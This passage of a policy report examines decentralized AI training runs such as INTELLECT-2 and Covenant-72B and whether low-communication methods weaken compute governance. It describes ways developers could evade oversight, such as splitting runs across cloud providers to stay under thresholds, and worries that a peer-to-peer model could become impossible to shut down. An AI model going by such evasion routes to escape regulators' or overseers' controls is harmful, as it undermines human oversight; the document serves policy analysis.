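Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain in the first row is less than one problem. The team also tried to teach the model to think for as long as the user requested, but it didn't learn to do so reliably. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmarking in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but say it is unclear whether this was caused by the decentralized procedure or by flaws that affect this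 kind of training in general. The test with older versions of the model suggests that the delay wasn't the cause, but it used a model one-twentieth the size.

### Prime Intellect returns to a single cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in the usual way, on a single cluster. The model, from late 2025, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, started from an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai and trained it further for two months on 512 H200s, a later version of the H100, connected by InfiniBand. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024. The team kept the division of labor from INTELLECT-2, with 44 machines generating answers and 16 updating the weights. The technique that had hidden delays from slow internet connections also kept chips within the cluster from waiting for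 the longest answers.

The company's business has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 it raised $130 million from investors led by Radical Ventures and including Nvidia, Intel and Dell. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, reports that the round valued it at $1 billion and calls it a "neocloud", a term for newer firms that rent out AI computing. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), it has more than 6,000 customers and, by its own account, over $100 million in annualized revenue. It sells computing power, tools for reinforcement learning and evaluation, isolated environments in which AI agents can run code, and inference, which means running finished models, but decentralized training is not listed among its products. One of its recent products is a coding agent. In *Rewriting Prime Agent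 in Rust*, Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) describe using it to rewrite its own software, with more than 2,000 agents working together.

### Covenant-72B

Other groups continued to train models from scratch over the internet. Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, was larger than INTELLECT-1, but a checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens scored only 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that score and presents a much better model, also called Covenant-72B. This model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1. The run was the largest of its kind when the paper was published in March 2026.

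The workers took 30 local steps per round, then compressed their pseudo-gradients far more than INTELLECT-1's workers had. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a worker sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This averages 64 × 14 / 4,096 = 0.22 bits per weight, a 146-fold reduction from 32 bits. The worker saved whatever it didn't send and added most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

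INTELLECT-1's outer step was simpler than DiLoCo's, with no Nesterov momentum and an initial learning rate of 1. When progress stalled late in the run, the team lowered the rate to 0.65, which helped, as the analysis by Khaled and colleagues would suggest.

Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, for a utilization of 94.5%. Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads at each node, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 0.22 bits per weight, one worker's update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The numbers fit if the limits apply to each of a worker's eight chips, but then each worker needed a connection of around 4 gigabits per second, much faster than an ordinary home line.

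Unlike INTELLECT-1, the run was open to anyone with suitable hardware, including at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in any round. A validator tested whether each update improved the model, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that worker than on other text. The second test exposed workers that copied someone else's update. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. The run was still partly centralized, because the validator chose which updates to use and every update passed through Cloudflare's storage service.

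| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 0.6 × 10^23 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | one cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | one cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1's scores are lower here than in the earlier table because Lidin and colleagues gave the models no worked examples before each question. Covenant-72B was about level with LLaMA-2 and K2, two centrally trained models of similar size, and used less compute than either. That is a stronger result than INTELLECT-1's, but again there was no centralized run on the same data to compare it with. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B finished its training on a selected mix that included instructions and math, which may have raised its MMLU score. After further training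 for conversation, Covenant-72B beat K2's chat version on one set of math problems, MATH (26.3 to 19.1), but lost on another, GSM8K (63.9 to 79.0).

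## Do these methods weaken the regulation of AI through computing power?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and computing power needed to build it. Code and data are easy to copy, so governments have trouble controlling them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much space and electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer. Compute is also quantifiable, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

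Several governments have set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above the same 10^26 threshold to publish information about their models' risks and report serious safety incidents.

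Low-communication training could make it harder to count a run's compute, detect the cluster, or control the chips. The evidence differs for each.

### Counting the compute

The EU and California thresholds apply to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so dividing a run among several sites doesn't change how much compute counts. A developer that wants to comply can add up the total as easily for scattered machines as for a single cluster. For INTELLECT-1, the number of parameters and training tokens is enough to calculate the total.

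Regulation is harder when a developer wants to hide how much computing power it uses in total. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. The parts of the run still have to exchange updates, and low-communication methods make this much more practical over ordinary connections. They say they don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

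In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball raised the same problem for know-your-customer rules, which would require data centers to check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a regulated model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained such a rule. If the threshold applies to each facility separately, a customer can stay below it at every one. Ball was worried about less familiar developers doing this, rather than OpenAI or other leading companies.

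Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use and how much data they send. Bye (2025), in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, suggests a government program could have the companies share this information. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection would be difficult without such sharing, and in mid-2025 they thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. The weakness comes from checking each provider separately, and adding up a customer's use across providers would fix much of it.

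### Seeing the cluster

How visible a training run is to regulators depends on who organizes it. Kryś and colleagues argue that policy discussions often confuse multi-site training, which has one coordinator, with decentralized training, which they define as having none. Multi-site training mostly helps large companies grow, while decentralized training creates most of the new problems for regulators.

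Large companies already train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centers aren't public. Companies do this mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one campus. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable would connect the sites. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build.

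That design uses ordinary data parallelism. A company that can pay for the data centers can also pay for the cables between them, so it doesn't need DiLoCo to train across several sites. Splitting up the training would also do little to hide it, because even a 300-megawatt site uses as much power as about 240,000 households, by Kryś and colleagues' conversion. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run.

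Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Bye that fears about multi-site training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their locations, and a government can track those companies' chip purchases. Bye adds that laying fiber-optic cables between sites would take construction that is easy to notice. This point is weaker than the others because Decoupled DiLoCo needed less than a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism in Google's simulations. Future multi-site runs may therefore not need new cables, though they would still need buildings, power and chips.

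Rules that define a cluster by its location are more vulnerable. Biden's order also required companies to report very large clusters, but it counted only machines in a single data center joined by fast networking. A company using low-communication training could have enough compute for a large run without owning any cluster that fits this definition. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds through modeling that rules on cluster size alone leave a gap, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and financial investigation to close it.

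### Controlling the chips

Chip controls are the least affected, because DiLoCo reduces communication, not computation. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain as relevant as before. The experiments with different numbers of workers strengthen their case, since adding DiLoCo workers usually means using somewhat more compute to reach the same quality. Participants also need enough memory, which is why each one in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 chips. Restricting sales of such chips therefore limits this kind of training as well as ordinary training.

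Low-communication training makes scattered chips more useful. Ball points out that export controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to work on these methods, and universities with a few hundred chips each could pool them. Controls on new chips can't stop people from combining chips they already have. But pooling is a one-time gain, limited by the number of chips in the country or group, and developers would have to buy more to keep growing.

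Reinforcement learning could loosen these limits somewhat, because most of the work in INTELLECT-2 was generating answers, which needs less memory and little communication. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 671 billion parameters. Bye reports that a shift towards reinforcement learning might remove the need for large facilities and new cables, although Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told her that this was highly uncertain. INTELLECT-2 still depended on a central cluster to update the weights.

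### Who could stop a run, and who should be able to?

Kryś and colleagues also worry that a model could become hard to shut down. Anyone can download the weights of an ordinary open model, but running it for many users still takes expensive clusters, and a government can act against their owners. If a peer-to-peer network trained and ran a model, there might be no one to hold responsible and no single machine whose removal would stop it.

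No large run has yet operated without central control. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both had central points of control, so a court could have ordered either one stopped. But some developers say they want to remove the coordinator, so this may change.

Their other concern is that decentralized groups could supply powerful models to anyone if the companies that now publish open models stopped. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging this by marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what people can already obtain. By that standard, decentralized training has added very little so far. Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, whose weights Meta had released in 2023.

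Many people who build these systems regard the loss of central control as the goal. The startup Pluralis writes in *Decentralized Training Looms* that it wants to create a "publicly owned" competitor to an "emerging oligopoly" of AI companies. Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-1 presented the run as proof that large-scale training is "no longer confined to large corporations". Kryś and colleagues also acknowledge that collectively owned models could protect people and countries from depending on a few suppliers, and that decentralized training could use private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, without the owners handing it over.

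The disagreement is partly about values. People who mainly fear misuse or loss of control want someone to be able to halt a dangerous training run, while those who are mainly worried about concentrated power don't want any company or government to be able to halt everyone else's. Both sides tend to assume that decentralized training will be powerful enough to matter, but Kryś and colleagues doubt that it will challenge the largest companies, which can adopt any improvement in the methods and apply it to far more chips.

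### How far behind are decentralized runs?

The table compares the largest decentralized runs with the thresholds. It also includes Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI made its forecast in December 2025, and for a hypothetical run on a volunteer network as large as Folding@home. In 2020, Folding@home simulated proteins on hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers.

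| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times below | 1,700 times below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times below | 210 times below |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times above | 5 times above |

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they probably won't catch up this decade, and it expects the difficulty to be gathering enough chips rather than connecting them.

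It used two precedents to estimate how large these networks could become. Folding@home suggests they could grow about 30-fold, and Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, suggests 3,000-fold. The same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, larger than Grok 4's. Pluralis also uses Bitcoin to argue that decentralized networks could outgrow any company. Bitcoin shows how much money a system of rewards can attract, but miners joined because it paid them. Covenant-72B also paid its participants, but attracted about 70. Folding@home is an uncertain guide because, as Kryś and colleagues caution, its computers did another kind of work, so its speed doesn't translate directly into AI training.

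Growth in the compute used for decentralized training may also have slowed since Epoch AI's starting point. Covenant-72B came about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate decentralized training isn't catching up.

The thresholds stay fixed while the frontier moves, so decentralized runs could reach the thresholds much sooner than they could catch up with the frontier. If their training compute grew 20-fold a year from the level of Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2027. If it grew fivefold a year, they would pass it in early 2028. At the same rates, they would pass 10^26 FLOP between late 2027 and mid-2029. Regulators would then have to decide who counts as the developer, which is easy for a run with a coordinator, like INTELLECT-1,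 but hard for a run without one.

### Strong models below the thresholds

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This makes some of the replies above less reassuring. According to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

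Compared with such a model, Covenant-72B is at most about 210 times behind in compute, not 1,000. With Epoch AI's growth rates, closing a gap of that size takes

ln(210) / ln(20/5) ≈ 3.9 years

That would be early 2030, around the end of the period in which Epoch AI thought catching up was unlikely. The gap in capability is probably much larger than the gap in compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and decentralized developers can use only published algorithms and those they discover themselves.

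The figure also affects visibility. Bye's article assumed that frontier runs would need gigawatts of power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and INTELLECT-1 achieved around 40% of that in practice. At this speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 H100s

This is about 260 times as many as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak, far more than volunteers have assembled. But it is only a tenth of the capacity of the largest data centers that Epoch AI counted, and about 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI separately estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world total. More organizations could therefore train a strong model than the gigawatt projections suggest, if they had algorithms as good as Anthropic's.

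backslashN called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written about most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest ones may have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third as much. If he is right, the threshold still covers the most capable models when they first appear, but not the equally capable ones that follow.

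Compute thresholds can miss strong models even without DiLoCo. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold whether its chips are in one building or in twenty. In 2024, Ball argued against thresholds mainly on these grounds, with decentralized training as an additional problem. He argued that as compute becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. But if lawmakers raise it to spare them, they miss strong models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. He noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks.

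Both halves of this dilemma appeared in late 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill because its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover startups. Less than two months later, Kaplan's figure showed that a threshold ten times higher would miss most of Anthropic's models. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

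### Would revenue be a better test?

California applies SB 53's heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company's revenue doesn't depend on where its chips are or how efficiently it uses them, and a revenue test spares the startups that Sacks worried about.

SB 53, however, applies the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP is outside the law no matter how much it earns. Anthropic is covered if even one of its models is above the threshold, but it must publish a report when releasing a model only if that model is itself above the threshold. The current law therefore still has the problem that Kaplan's figure showed. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California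 still has several choices to make, including which companies the law should cover.

A law based on revenue alone would cover every Claude model but miss most decentralized projects. Prime Intellect's reported revenue is about a fifth of California's threshold, and a group that gives its models away may have none. For now, those projects are so far behind the frontier that the omission does little harm. If they came close to it, regulators would need a test based on the model itself, and chip controls to limit the compute available to groups that ignored the law.

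OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a test of that kind, in which companies agree not to go below a certain training loss until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit applies regardless of how many chips a developer uses or where they are. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that training loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is also the stage that is easiest to spread across distant computers.
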